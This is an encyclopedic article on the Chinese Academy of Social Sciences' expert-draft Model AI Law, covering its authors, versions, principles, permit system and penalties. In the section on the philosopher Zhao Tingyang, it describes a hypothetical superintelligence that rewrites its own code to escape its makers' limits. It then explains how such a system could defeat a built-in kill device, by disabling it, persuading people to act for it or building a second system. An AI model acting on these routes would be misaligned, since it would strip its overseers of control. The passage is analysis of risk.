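# AI Ethics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Its Model Artificial Intelligence Law

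## The two CASS institutes and the origin of the draft law

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能示范法, or Model AI Law) is a proposed statute to regulate AI in China. A group of scholars under Zhou Hui, a lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), has published several versions since August 2023. It is not a government bill and has no legal force. The text sets out principles for AI, requires a government permit for products and services on a "negative list", and assigns duties to AI developers and providers.

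China has rules for particular kinds of AI but no general AI law. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that academics had put forward two complete proposals for one as of early 2025. These were the Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft, a rival March 2024 text by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues at other universities.

CASS employs both philosophers who work on AI ethics and lawyers who write bills. The Model AI Law contains ethical principles such as fairness and human control, but these principles are common in Chinese and international AI policy, so their inclusion is not enough evidence that the philosophers contributed to the law.

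### The academy and its institutes

CASS is China's national academy for the social sciences and humanities. It was founded in 1977, reports to the State Council (China's cabinet), and works mainly through specialized research institutes. Although CASS is a state body, its researchers' proposals do not carry the authority of the government or the legislature.

The Institute of Law carries out legal research, and some of its members also draft legislation. Zhou Hui was deputy director of its office for network and information law when version 1.0 of the Model AI Law appeared. He also chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation, according to Graham Webster's introduction to a set of expert comments on the draft in *Forum*. Zhou signed an essay in May 2024 as deputy director and associate research fellow. According to Nanchang University's *中国社会科学院法学院周辉副教授莅临南昌大学法学院开展“人工智能立法：全球治理与中国方案”主题讲座*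 (2025), a report of a guest lecture, he was still deputy director that December and was also an associate professor at the academy's own university. In *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, a January article in China Daily, Cao (2026) describes him as an associate research fellow at the Institute of Law but does not mention the office, so it is unclear whether he is still its deputy director.

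The department of philosophy of science and technology is the part of the Institute of Philosophy closest to AI ethics. Its director, Duan Weiwen, spoke on a panel about ethics compliance at a University of Hong Kong conference in December 2023, four months after version 1.0 of the draft law. The organisers asked the speakers how China's system of ethics review, in which a committee usually assesses research or technology projects against ethical standards, had operated in practice and how it affected generative AI. Another speaker came from the research institute of Tencent, a large internet company. Zhou Hui's project had set out to survey the same review system, but this shared subject does not show that Duan had any contact with the drafters.

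### What an expert draft is

An expert draft is a bill that scholars write for lawmakers to consult. It looks like a statute, with chapters and numbered articles, but has no legal force. When the Scholars' Draft came out, the state-run Global Times reported that scholars usually offer two or three such drafts before China passes an important law.

Webster explains that some drafts feed directly into legislative work and visibly influence the official text that the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, publishes for comment. In other cases the whole effort falters, as CASS has experienced directly.

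In the early 2000s a government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua (not Zhou Hui) to work on a law protecting personal information. The team produced its draft in 2005, but the legislative effort then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it in the late 2010s, technology and related law had changed so much that the draft was no longer suitable. According to Webster, little of its content is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

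Zhou Hanhua had also argued for a new agency devoted to personal data. Mingli Shi, a commentator in the same collection, notes that the 2021 law instead gave the coordinating role to an existing body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and that supervision is still split among several ministries and regulators. The Model AI Law 1.0 takes up an idea similar to Zhou's by proposing a single National AI Office.

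Wang and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same law. They give it as an example of experts having "substantially shaped" Chinese legislation, citing the same interview with Zhou Hanhua that Webster relies on. The two readings can be partly reconciled, because scholars may influence a law through years of advice and debate even if lawmakers set a particular text aside. But the 2005 case is discouraging for the prospects of an expert draft, since that text left little trace even though a government office had requested it. Wang and all four colleagues are also named on version 3.0 of the Model AI Law.

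The AI draft seems to have started further from government than the 2005 text did. Wang and colleagues describe both academic AI proposals as bottom-up initiatives. The drafters presented version 1.0 as a reference for legislative work and said they expected to revise it in a version 2.0.

### The State Council's plan and the ethics review survey

In 2023, an official plan for an AI law coincided with a CASS research project that was already studying how China regulated AI.

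The plan matters because of how Chinese law is ranked. Wang and colleagues distinguish four tiers, from highest to lowest: laws from the national legislature, administrative regulations from the State Council, departmental and local regulations, and lower-level "normative documents". China's main AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, are in the third tier. In his contribution to *人工智能法* (*Artificial Intelligence Law*), a collection of short essays by legal scholars (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Zhou Hui argues that this low rank limits both the activities the rules can cover and the regulatory tools they can use. He therefore wants a law from the legislature itself.

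The State Council included an AI law in its 2023 legislative work plan, published in early June. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft "will be submitted" to the NPC's Standing Committee that year. The plan itself, as quoted by the law professor Zheng Zhifeng in Yang and colleagues, committed the State Council only to *prepare* to submit one (预备提请). This weaker wording has proved more accurate, since the government has still not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers that covers the plans up to 2026.

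Version 1.0 did not come from a project whose stated purpose was to write a law. Its heading, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), names a CASS "Major National Condition Research Project", a type of study in which the academy surveys conditions in the country. This one, going by its title, was to investigate how far China had got in building a system for reviewing the ethics of AI and regulating it. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, arranged the translation.)

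Ethics was therefore part of the draft's background from the start, but as a subject of legal study. A legal scholar led the project, which studied how Chinese institutions review and regulate AI. The project's title alone does not indicate that philosophers took part.

Zhou Hui's later remarks suggest why a survey of ethics review might lead to a bill. When students at his December 2024 lecture asked about AI ethics, he replied that internal governance arrangements were still immature. He said that leading companies lacked guidance on how to carry out ethics governance, and that this governance was abstract and proceeded case by case, which made it difficult to review a particular use of AI. He added that the experts involved were not representative or neutral enough, and concluded, in Nanchang University's account, that AI governance should move towards rules. He spoke more than a year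 after version 1.0, so his remarks are not a record of what the team thought in 2023, but they fit a project that began with ethics review and ended with a proposed statute.

Some of the team had worked on the subject earlier. In 2021 Zhou Hui, Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and others published *AI Governance: Scenarios, Principles and Rules* (人工智能治理：场景、原则与规则) with the China Social Sciences Press. Yang Jianjun, one of the scholars behind the rival Scholars' Draft, and colleagues cite the book when explaining what AI safety should include, such as robustness, harmlessness and prevention.

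### The versions

Version 1.0 came out in mid-August 2023. Wang and colleagues date it to 15 August, the day China's interim rules on generative AI took effect. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)”* gives 16 August.

The text has 73 articles in seven chapters: general principles; support and promotion of AI; the management system, which contains the negative list; the obligations of developers and providers; a "comprehensive governance mechanism", which covers the regulator's powers; legal responsibilities; and supplementary provisions, including definitions. The chapter on obligations is the longest, with 18 articles. Some of the drafting is rough. For example, Article 63 penalises work without a permit as a violation of Article 32, which concerns requests for clarification, but the permit requirement is in Article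 24.

The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, about three weeks later. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes it as an update that addresses safety issues and the division of responsibilities and leaves room for further revision.

Version 2.0 had a more public launch on 16 April 2024, at a conference that CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted with Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the main additions concerned open-source AI and intellectual property, including the handling of training data and the protection of AI-generated output. Zhou Hui's essay in Yang and colleagues describes other proposals absent from version 1.0, including tax credits for spending on AI safety, special zones where cities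 would have more freedom in governing AI, and a committee of ethics experts under the AI regulator. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) is a multilingual edition intended for foreign readers, and its description presents the text as a contribution to comparative debate and a possible guide to compliance.

The multilingual edition of version 3.0 is dated 28 June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes its new elements, which include a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, clauses on users' rights, and a procedure for checking whether laws and policies still suit the technology. Version 1.0 already gave users a right to demand an explanation when an AI product or service had a large impact on their rights and interests. The tax and open-source measures in the description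 of version 3.0 date back at least to version 2.0.

Version 3.0 appears to be the latest. Tongji University's *王伟* (2026), a June 2026 staff page for co-author Wang Wei, lists his work on versions 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 but no later version.

Wang and colleagues describe the software-style numbering as a way to keep the text adaptable while its core principles stay in place. Zhou Hui has written that both the principles and the detailed rules should change with research and practice. A citation to "the Model AI Law" alone is not specific enough, because a provision in version 2.0 may have no counterpart in version 1.0.

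### The authors

The heading of version 1.0 in DigiChina's translation names only the research group. Version 3.0 lists thirty people, with Zhou Hui first and the rest in roughly alphabetical order, but without affiliations or any indication of who wrote which part.

Other publications give affiliations for some of them. Wang and colleagues listed their own posts in early 2025. Zhu Yue taught law at Tongji University and Di Xingsi at Guangzhou University, while Wang Wei was a doctoral candidate at the University of Hong Kong. Wang Wei joined Tongji's law school in April 2026. Zhu Lingfeng was data protection officer at the company Dreamsmart Group. Wang Xiang gave his affiliation as an information centre and trade-standards laboratory under the General Administration of Customs. The group therefore extends well beyond CASS and includes people from business and at least one from a government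 body, though nothing indicates that Wang Xiang took part on the government's behalf.

The team has also stayed partly the same. The 2021 book names three authors, all of whom are on the list for version 3.0. Wang Jun is on that list too, and the writer Johanna Costigan identifies him in Webster's collection as an author of version 1.0. Wang Jun defended that version by arguing that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

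Duan Weiwen is not among the thirty listed authors. None of them is identified on the list as a philosopher, and the only one with a CASS affiliation in these publications, Zhou Hui, works at the Institute of Law. The Institute of Philosophy could still have contributed, since the list omits affiliations and a scholar can advise a drafting team without being listed as an author.

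## Ethical ideas and how the draft turns them into duties

### The philosophers' arguments

Duan Weiwen, of the Institute of Philosophy, has published on the ethics of robots since at least 2015, including a 2021 article subtitled "from robot ethics to moral machines". He was also an expert adviser to *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a Fudan University report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Duan is not listed in the report's writing group, so its text is not evidence of his own views.

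Zhao Tingyang, another CASS philosopher, has written at length about the dangers of AI. Ding summarises a long essay by Zhao in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Ding gives Zhao's affiliation as CASS but does not name an institute.

Zhao separates near dangers from distant ones. The near dangers are unemployment, AI weapons, people's growing estrangement from one another, and a paradox about self-driving cars. He distinguishes this paradox from the trolley problem, which concerns whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

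The distant danger is superintelligence, and his argument about it has roughly four premises:

1. Superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.
2. Humans and a superintelligence would come into conflict if they had to compete for resources.
3. A system that could modify its own programming could remove the limits its makers had set.
4. Present-day politics cannot manage a danger of this kind.

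Zhao concludes that superintelligence needs certain baseline safety conditions. Energy would have to be practically unlimited, for example through extremely efficient solar power. Each system would contain a kind of bomb that would destroy it if it tried to change its programming. Finally, the world would need a new global political order, which Zhao calls "all-under-heaven" (tianxia). Ding states the reason for the energy condition directly, while the third and fourth premises are inferences from the remedies Zhao proposes.

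One objection is that a superintelligent system might disable the bomb, or might never set it off because it could do great harm without changing its own code. For example, it could persuade people to act for it or build a second system without the bomb. Zhao's political condition might reduce the risk of a second system by preventing anyone from running an unprotected one, but safety would then depend on a world order that does not exist.

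Zhao returned to the subject in a 2022 book. Xuejian Zhou's review of the book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, begins with some people's doubts about whether Chinese philosophy can address the questions AI raises.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) also addresses one of Zhao's concerns, human control. Article 4 calls for humans to be able to "continuously supervise and control AI". But Zhao's device would act without a human decision, while the draft relies on people to supervise a system and step in.

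The draft has little else in common with his work. It encourages energy saving (Article 9) and leaves world governance to cooperation between states (Article 11). It has no article on AI weapons or on people who lose their jobs to AI. None of this suggests that the drafters used his work.

### Four principles and their duties

Zhou Hui writes in his essay on version 2.0 of the draft, in Yang and colleagues, that the first chapter sets out principles and that the chapter on obligations should turn them into measures that companies can carry out and regulators can supervise.

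Version 1.0 already had this structure. The difference between a principle and a duty affects enforcement because Article 61, the general article on fines, covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51. The principles come earlier, so the regulator could not use it to fine a company for breaching a principle alone. The range may be a drafting error, since it leaves out Article 33, on safety, and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own responsibilities.

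**Human control.** The principle in Article 4 applies to everyone who develops, provides or uses AI, but the matching duty in Article 50 applies only to providers of products and services on the negative list. They must ensure that humans can intervene in an automated system, or take it over, at any time. Developers of listed products have no such duty, although Article 42 requires them to cooperate with providers. This is a weakness, because a provider may struggle to add a means of takeover if the developer did not plan for one.

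Article 50 also does not specify whether the provider's staff or the person using the product should be able to take over, or how quickly a takeover must work. A takeover that needs ten seconds would be of little use in a fast-moving car.

**Transparency and explanation.** Article 6 states the principle, and Articles 35 and 36 contain the duties. Under Article 35, a provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI service before they start using it, unless this is clear from the situation. Providers must also label synthetic content and explain the product's basic principles, purpose and main workings. They must tell users what rights they have and where to seek a remedy. They must make this information understandable to children, older people and people with disabilities.

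Article 36 lets users ask how a product or service makes its decisions if it has a large impact on individuals' rights and interests. The developer must help the provider answer, and users may complain if the explanation is unreasonable.

**Fairness.** Article 8 prohibits "unreasonable differential treatment". The word "unreasonable" leaves room for some differences, such as a higher insurance premium for a driver with many accidents. Under Article 37, developers must act to prevent harmful bias when they process and label training data, design the model and test it. Providers must do so by managing the data that goes into the system and the results that come out.

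This division makes sense, since bias can enter at either stage. But the draft does not define harmful bias or set a test for it. For example, a lender could approve equal shares of applicants from two groups or apply one standard of risk to everyone. These approaches can produce different results, and Article 37 gives no guidance on which is fair.

**Accountability.** Article 7 makes developers, providers and users of AI each responsible for their own activities. The draft places responsibility on people and organisations, not on the AI system.

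Under Article 66, a developer or provider that has failed to meet its obligations under the law must pay compensation when AI infringes someone's personal rights and interests and causes damage, unless it proves that it was not at fault. This rule, called a presumption of fault, helps injured people because the developer or provider usually holds the evidence about how its system works. The article does not extend this liability to users, even though Article 7 makes them responsible for their own conduct.

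### A hard case: the refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI model's assessment, and the developer cannot fully explain how the model reached it.

The applicant must first qualify as a user, because Article 36 gives the right to an explanation only to users. Article 71 defines users as people or organisations that make use of AI. An applicant who deals directly with the bank's AI service probably qualifies. But if bank staff run a model bought from a software company, the user may be the bank, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation. Article 66 is broader, since it bases compensation on the losses of users or "affected individuals".

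If the applicant qualifies, a refused loan would probably count as a large impact, although version 1.0 sets no threshold. The provider would then have to respond. It could describe the data the model uses, or change one input, such as the applicant's income, and see whether the result changes. This test might show that a higher income would have led to approval, even if nobody can explain the model as a whole.

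It is unclear whether that would be enough. Article 36 allows the provider to take account of the industry's level of technological development, so the provider could argue that no one can explain such a model better. The article neither bans models that cannot be fully explained nor entitles the applicant to a new decision by a human. A duty to give the main reasons for every refusal would protect applicants better, but it might also keep some accurate models out of lending.

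Compensation would be harder to obtain. The refusal alone does not show that the bank or the developer infringed the applicant's rights or failed in a duty. Discrimination would be a stronger ground, because Article 37 requires both developers and providers to prevent it. But the applicant would need some evidence of bias, which is hard to find in a model that even its developer cannot explain. The presumption of fault does not help if, as the wording suggests, the applicant must first show that the company failed in a duty.

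Company records could help. Providers must keep risk records for at least three years (Article 38) and audit their data, models and results at least every two years (Article 46). Version 1.0 does not give the applicant a right to see these documents, but the regulator can demand an explanation and an outside audit if it finds a significant risk (Article 54).

### Article 14 and socialist core values

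Article 14 is also among the general principles but is more specific than the others. It requires AI activities to adhere to "socialist core values", twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, equality and the rule of law. It also bans generating certain content. Some of the bans are political, such as those on urging people to subvert the state or bring down socialism, and on harming the country's image. Others cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information.

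The rest of the article protects intellectual property, trade secrets, privacy, reputation, physical and mental health, and the rights of consumers and workers. It also prohibits companies from using advantages in data or algorithms to compete unfairly.

The draft's ethics include both loyalty to the political system and the protection of individuals, and these aims can conflict. A system that answers a political question openly may satisfy the principle of transparency but break a content ban, and Article 14 does not explain how to choose between them. Article 61 does not cover Article 14, so punishment for banned content would depend largely on other laws. Article 68 refers to those laws for public security offences and crimes.

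### Ethics review in the draft

Article 14 also requires respect for "social ethics and moral principles", without defining them. For judging particular projects, the draft relies on ethics review.

Article 40 of Version 1.0 requires developers and providers to carry out ethics reviews under the relevant national rules, and the draft does not create its own review procedure. For products and services on the negative list, Article 25 also makes a sound ethics review system a condition of obtaining a permit. Article 26 requires applicants to submit material on how they have put that system into practice.

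The general national rules on ethics review were still a draft when version 1.0 came out in August 2023. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published the final text, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), that October. The measures cover research in all fields, and Article 4 requires an institution that works on AI to set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

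Relying on outside rules means the draft doesn't duplicate them and can stay current when they change. But it also means ministries could weaken the duty in Article 40 without going back to the legislature.

Version 2.0 places an ethics committee under the AI regulator. According to Zhou Hui's essay in Yang and colleagues, the committee would study ethical questions and guide ethics reviews. This could help with the lack of guidance for companies, a problem he raised later in 2024. It is less clear whether it would resolve his other complaint, that the experts in AI ethics were not neutral or representative enough. His essay does not explain how the regulator would choose the members or whether any would be philosophers.

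### The official measures of April 2026

Ten government bodies have since issued detailed rules on ethics review for AI. They adopted the rules on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and released them in early April. Unlike the Model AI Law, the rules are in force. If the legislature had passed version 1.0 of the model law, Article 40 would now direct companies to these rules.

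Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains a translation of the final text. The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order. Before such a project begins, its leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee or to an outside service centre. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a review meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. Follow-up reviews usually take place at least once a year.

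Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom a government department selects:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with risks to safety or health.

A model that assesses loans does not clearly fit any of these categories, so it might need only the ordinary review.

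The committees examine six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The August 2025 draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), had no separate point on privacy and placed human well-being last. The final text places human well-being first.

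Most of these subjects also appear in version 1.0. The 2026 measures are broader on human control. Reviewers of every project must consider whether users can control and intervene in the system's basic operation, while the takeover duty in Article 50 of version 1.0 covers only providers on the negative list. Version 1.0 is stronger on individual rights. Under the 2026 measures, the committee considers whether developers have used effective technical means to make a system more explainable, but the refused loan applicant could not use the measures to demand an explanation. The measures also contain no rule on compensation.

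The measures set no new penalties and rely on existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. MIIT confirms this in its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), and also writes that companies lack technical means, complete standards and tools for governing ethics. The explanation does not mention the Model AI Law.

Another problem is that reviews overlap. Cheng Ying, a researcher at a government-affiliated telecommunications institute, reported in Yang and colleagues that companies found it hard to separate ethics review from the assessment of large AI models. Version 1.0 requires a safety evaluation in Article 39 and an ethics review in Article 40 but does not explain how they fit together. The 2026 measures partly address the overlap by allowing a project to skip the second expert review if another filing or approval procedure already covers ethics.

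It is too early to judge how well the measures work. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the government would first test the system in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI.

### Evidence of a link between the institutes

CASS was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 rules on ethics review, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's notice. Article 40 of the draft law would direct companies to those rules. The notice names the academy as a whole, so it is not evidence that the Institute of Philosophy took part or had any contact with Zhou Hui's team.

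*China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the bodies that jointly issued the 2026 measures. That academy mainly covers the natural sciences and is separate from CASS, which was not one of the issuers.

The documents about the draft law contain no direct evidence of a link either. The author list of version 3.0 identifies nobody as a philosopher. Zhou Hui's essay on version 2.0 cites no philosophical work and mentions no philosopher or joint event, even where it discusses the ethics committee. A membership list for the 2023 research project, or a record of whom the drafters consulted, could show whether the philosophers took part.

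## The negative list and the control of risky AI

Under Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, anyone who wants to develop or offer an AI product or service on the "negative list" must first get a government permit, while providers of other AI products and services only have to file information with the authorities (Article 23).

Article 24 allows a company to work on a product on the negative list once it has a permit, so the list is not a set of bans. Johanna Costigan, in Webster's collection of comments, nevertheless describes it as naming firms and services that are "off-limits". Article 59 uses the same term for something closer to a blacklist. It lets the regulator list foreign organisations and individuals whose AI activities harm China's security or its citizens' rights, and restrict or prohibit their AI work in the country.

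### How the regulator would choose what to list

The draft does not contain the list. The national regulator would lead the writing of it and update it periodically. Article 23, in DigiChina's translation, sets two tests. One is how important the AI is to economic and social development. The other is how much harm national security, the public interest, economic order, or the rights of individuals and organisations would suffer if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed the system, or illegally obtained or used it.

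An AI system that manages a power grid would easily meet both tests. A harder case is a hospital system that reads scans and misses tumours in young patients because its training data included few scans of young people. If nobody has attacked the system and the hospital uses it lawfully, the second test does not clearly cover this harm, because it refers to interference and illegal acts. The regulator might still list the system because of its importance to society, but Article 23 does not specify whether meeting one test is enough.

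Other articles do deal with accidents. Article 33, for example, requires safety testing before release and stable operation afterwards. But some protections, including the duty to let humans take over, apply only to listed products, so they might not cover a system that the second test misses. Adding the words "or malfunctions" would solve the problem. According to Zhang Linghan's summary in Yang and colleagues, the Scholars' Draft has broader wording, which refers to how much harm an AI system might cause and does not mention attacks.

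### A listed product, from application to revocation

If the regulator has listed AI systems that balance supply and demand on city power grids, a company that wants to build one needs a permit before it starts research and development. It may offer the system to grid operators only if its permit also covers providing it (Article 24).

Under Article 25, an applicant must be a legal entity established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. The applicant needs dedicated staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance. It must have working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, as well as technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding.

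A foreign company could therefore qualify only through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen in charge. Article 41 lets overseas developers and providers appoint a representative in China, but a representative alone would not satisfy Article 25.

Article 26 requires applications to include a safety assessment report and summaries of the logs on technical safeguards. This is awkward for a first application, because the company has to apply before development begins and may have no system to assess. The draft does not shorten this list for research permits.

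The regulator has 10 working days for a preliminary review, in which it can ask the company to correct or add to its documents. If the documents are complete, it must decide within 45 days, and its head can approve a 10-day extension (Article 27). In the Chinese text, the preliminary review and the 45-day period both start when the regulator accepts the application, so the longest wait from that date is 55 days.

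The regulator must give written reasons for a refusal. If it misses the deadline, the company does not receive a permit by default, but a higher body can order the regulator to act and discipline the officials responsible (Article 70). The draft does not specify whether the time a company spends correcting its documents counts toward the deadline.

Each permit states how long it lasts and what it covers. The company must apply again if it goes beyond that scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks (Article 29). Extending the grid system from one city to a whole province would probably require a new application. On a literal reading, an update that makes the system safer would too, because the article refers to any change in risk, not only an increase.

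This could conflict with Article 34, which requires companies to fix security defects immediately. A company that found a dangerous fault might have to repair it at once and also wait for permission to use the repaired version. An exception for urgent safety fixes would help.

The regulator may suspend a permit if the company breaks the law and has a major safety incident, a series of incidents or repeated penalties. It then sets a deadline for corrections. If the company misses the deadline, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension, the regulator may revoke the permit (Article 28). Suspension and revocation are both optional, so a company could keep its permit even after several incidents.

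### Filing for unlisted services

A chatbot that suggests recipes would probably take the easier route, which lets its provider launch it first and file within 10 working days (Article 44). The filing includes contact details, the service's name and field, the types of algorithm it uses, a safety self-assessment and some information for the public. If the documents are complete, the authority must register them and issue a number within 30 working days (Article 45). The chatbot could therefore run for 40 working days before it has a filing number.

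China's existing rules are stricter. Wang and colleagues explain that providers of certain recommendation, deepfake and generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them.

McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, report that in practice regulators have treated the filing of generative AI models more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe. The Cyberspace Administration had by then published a list of 117 models and products that had completed the procedure. Article 45 leaves less room for this because it requires the authority to register any complete set of documents, although an official who disliked a safety self-assessment could still call it incomplete.

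Version 2.0 narrowed the duty to file. According to Zhou Hui's essay in Yang and colleagues, the provider of an unlisted service has to file only once it reaches a certain number of users, which he does not specify. Organisations that only carry out research and development do not have to file, but this exemption changes little, because Article 44 of version 1.0 already placed the duty on providers alone.

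Zhou Hui aims to reduce the cost of reviews and permits while controlling the main risks in advance. However, the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A program that helps twenty hospitals set drug doses could do more harm than a photo filter with ten million users. The user threshold is safe only if the regulator puts small but dangerous services on the negative list.

### Foundation models and open source

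A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so a fault in one can spread to many products. Article 43 of version 1.0 gives its developers extra duties whether or not the model is on the negative list. They must:

- manage security risks, and manage the model and its data;
- set fair rules for using the model that spell out the duties of companies building on it, and not abuse a dominant market position;
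- help those companies meet their legal obligations;
- stop serving companies that seriously break the law;
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development;
- publish a social responsibility report every year.

Qiheng Chen, another contributor to Webster's collection, sees this as progress. China's rules on generative AI treat both the company that builds a model and the company that sells a service based on it as service providers. Version 1.0 separates them and requires the developer to help the provider with tasks such as explaining the model or assessing its risks. Chen argues that this would prevent developers from using contracts or trade secrets to avoid responsibility.

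Outside supervision could be weak because the developer sets up the supervising body. Article 43 does not specify who chooses the members, what they may inspect or whether they can halt work on a dangerous model. It also sets no minimum content for the yearly report. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI interprets the article as having the independent body write this report, but the text requires the developer to publish it. A report by the independent body would be more useful, since the company would have less control over what the public learned.

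Chen's main objection is that version 1.0 does not treat open-source models differently. Researchers who release a model for free may not have the money to keep meeting legal requirements. Chen adds that open-source models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models to themselves.

The duty to stop serving lawbreakers is especially hard to apply to open-source models, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Han Xuzhi, a law scholar writing in Yang and colleagues, argues that providers of open-source models cannot effectively control what others later do with them. He would exclude free open-source provision from the law entirely.

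Version 2.0 does not go that far. Zhou Hui writes that people who provide free, open-source AI may have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. Version 2.0 also proposes compliance guidance for open-source projects. This answers part of Chen's objection, but lower liability after something goes wrong doesn't remove the cost of setting up a supervisory body or writing a yearly report.

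A full exemption is also risky, because a free model can be as dangerous as a paid one. Han's own point about later uses implies that the developer has the best chance to reduce the risk before release. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a duty to test powerful models but exempt small projects from the yearly report.

### Fines and liability

For an ordinary breach of the duties it covers, Article 61 of version 1.0 has the regulator order corrections, issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and suspend or end the service. If the company refuses to make corrections, the regulator can fine it up to 1 million yuan. The managers and staff directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

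Serious violations carry a fine of up to 50 million yuan or up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. The article does not specify which limit applies. The two are equal only at a revenue of 1.25 billion yuan, so the maximum fine for any other company is unclear.

| Previous year's revenue (yuan) | 4% of revenue | Maximum fine if the lower limit applies | Maximum fine if the higher limit applies |
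|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 8 million | 8 million | 50 million |
| 1.25 billion | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| 10 billion | 400 million | 50 million | 400 million |

The smallest company in the table could lose a quarter of a year's revenue under the higher limit, while the largest would lose at most 0.5% under the lower one, which might not deter it. The regulator might also be free to choose between the limits. Under Article 62, it is to consider factors such as intent, damage and past violations when it sets a fine, but these do not determine the limit.

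Article 63 sets a separate penalty for working without a permit, and the fine has only the 4% limit. A start-up with no revenue in the previous year would therefore face a maximum fine of zero, although the regulator could still order it to stop. Article 61 would not fill this gap because it does not cover Article 24, which contains the permit rule.

Article 63 mistakenly refers to Article 32, and a company could also use this error to challenge a fine, although the description of the offence makes the intended meaning clear. In the Chinese text, Article 64 also mistakenly cites Article 42 for the cancellation of filings, when the rule is in Article 49.

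Under Article 69, the regulator also treats a violation as minor and does not punish it if an evaluation finds the company's compliance programme effective. The article makes no exception for serious violations, so a company facing a fine of 50 million yuan might pay nothing.

Version 3.0 instead changes the liability rules for generative AI. The team released it at a forum on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily, three months before the multilingual edition. Its "safe harbor" protects providers from some claims if they meet certain conditions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) explains that the rule concerns liability for infringement. The proposal also recommends clearer rules on when developers may use protected works to train open-source foundation models.

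In 2024, Cheng Ying proposed that China's AI law use "notice and takedown", in which a provider avoids liability by removing infringing material after a complaint. This works better for a copied picture than for a false medical answer, which may hurt someone before anyone complains.

For small firms, Zhou and colleagues list tax incentives, third-party evaluation and incentives for open source. These measures could make compliance cheaper, but they do not exempt small firms from it. The description of version 3.0 still includes permits and filing based on a negative list.

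### A list or risk grades?

The most common objection to the list in 2023 was that nobody knew what would be on it. Jason Zhou wrote in Webster's collection that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents, and that the draft did not explain how the regulator would develop it. Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back the technology. She also found no criteria for the list in the draft, which is a slight overstatement because Article 23 contains two tests. However, those tests are so general that they could justify a very short list or a very long one.

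Zhou Hui's 2024 essay on version 2.0 defended the list over sorting AI into grades of risk, with stricter rules for higher grades. He argues that AI changes quickly and that unclear grading standards would make it harder for companies to plan and more expensive for them to comply. With a list, a company can look up its product and see whether it needs a permit.

In principle this is an advantage, but only if the entries are specific. A company can easily tell whether "AI that controls a city power grid" covers its product, but "AI with a major effect on the public interest" is as unclear as a risk grade. Article 73 helps by requiring the regulator to publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect. Later changes only have to be published promptly, so a company could suddenly find a service it already sells on the list, and version 1.0 gives it no extra time to obtain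 a permit.

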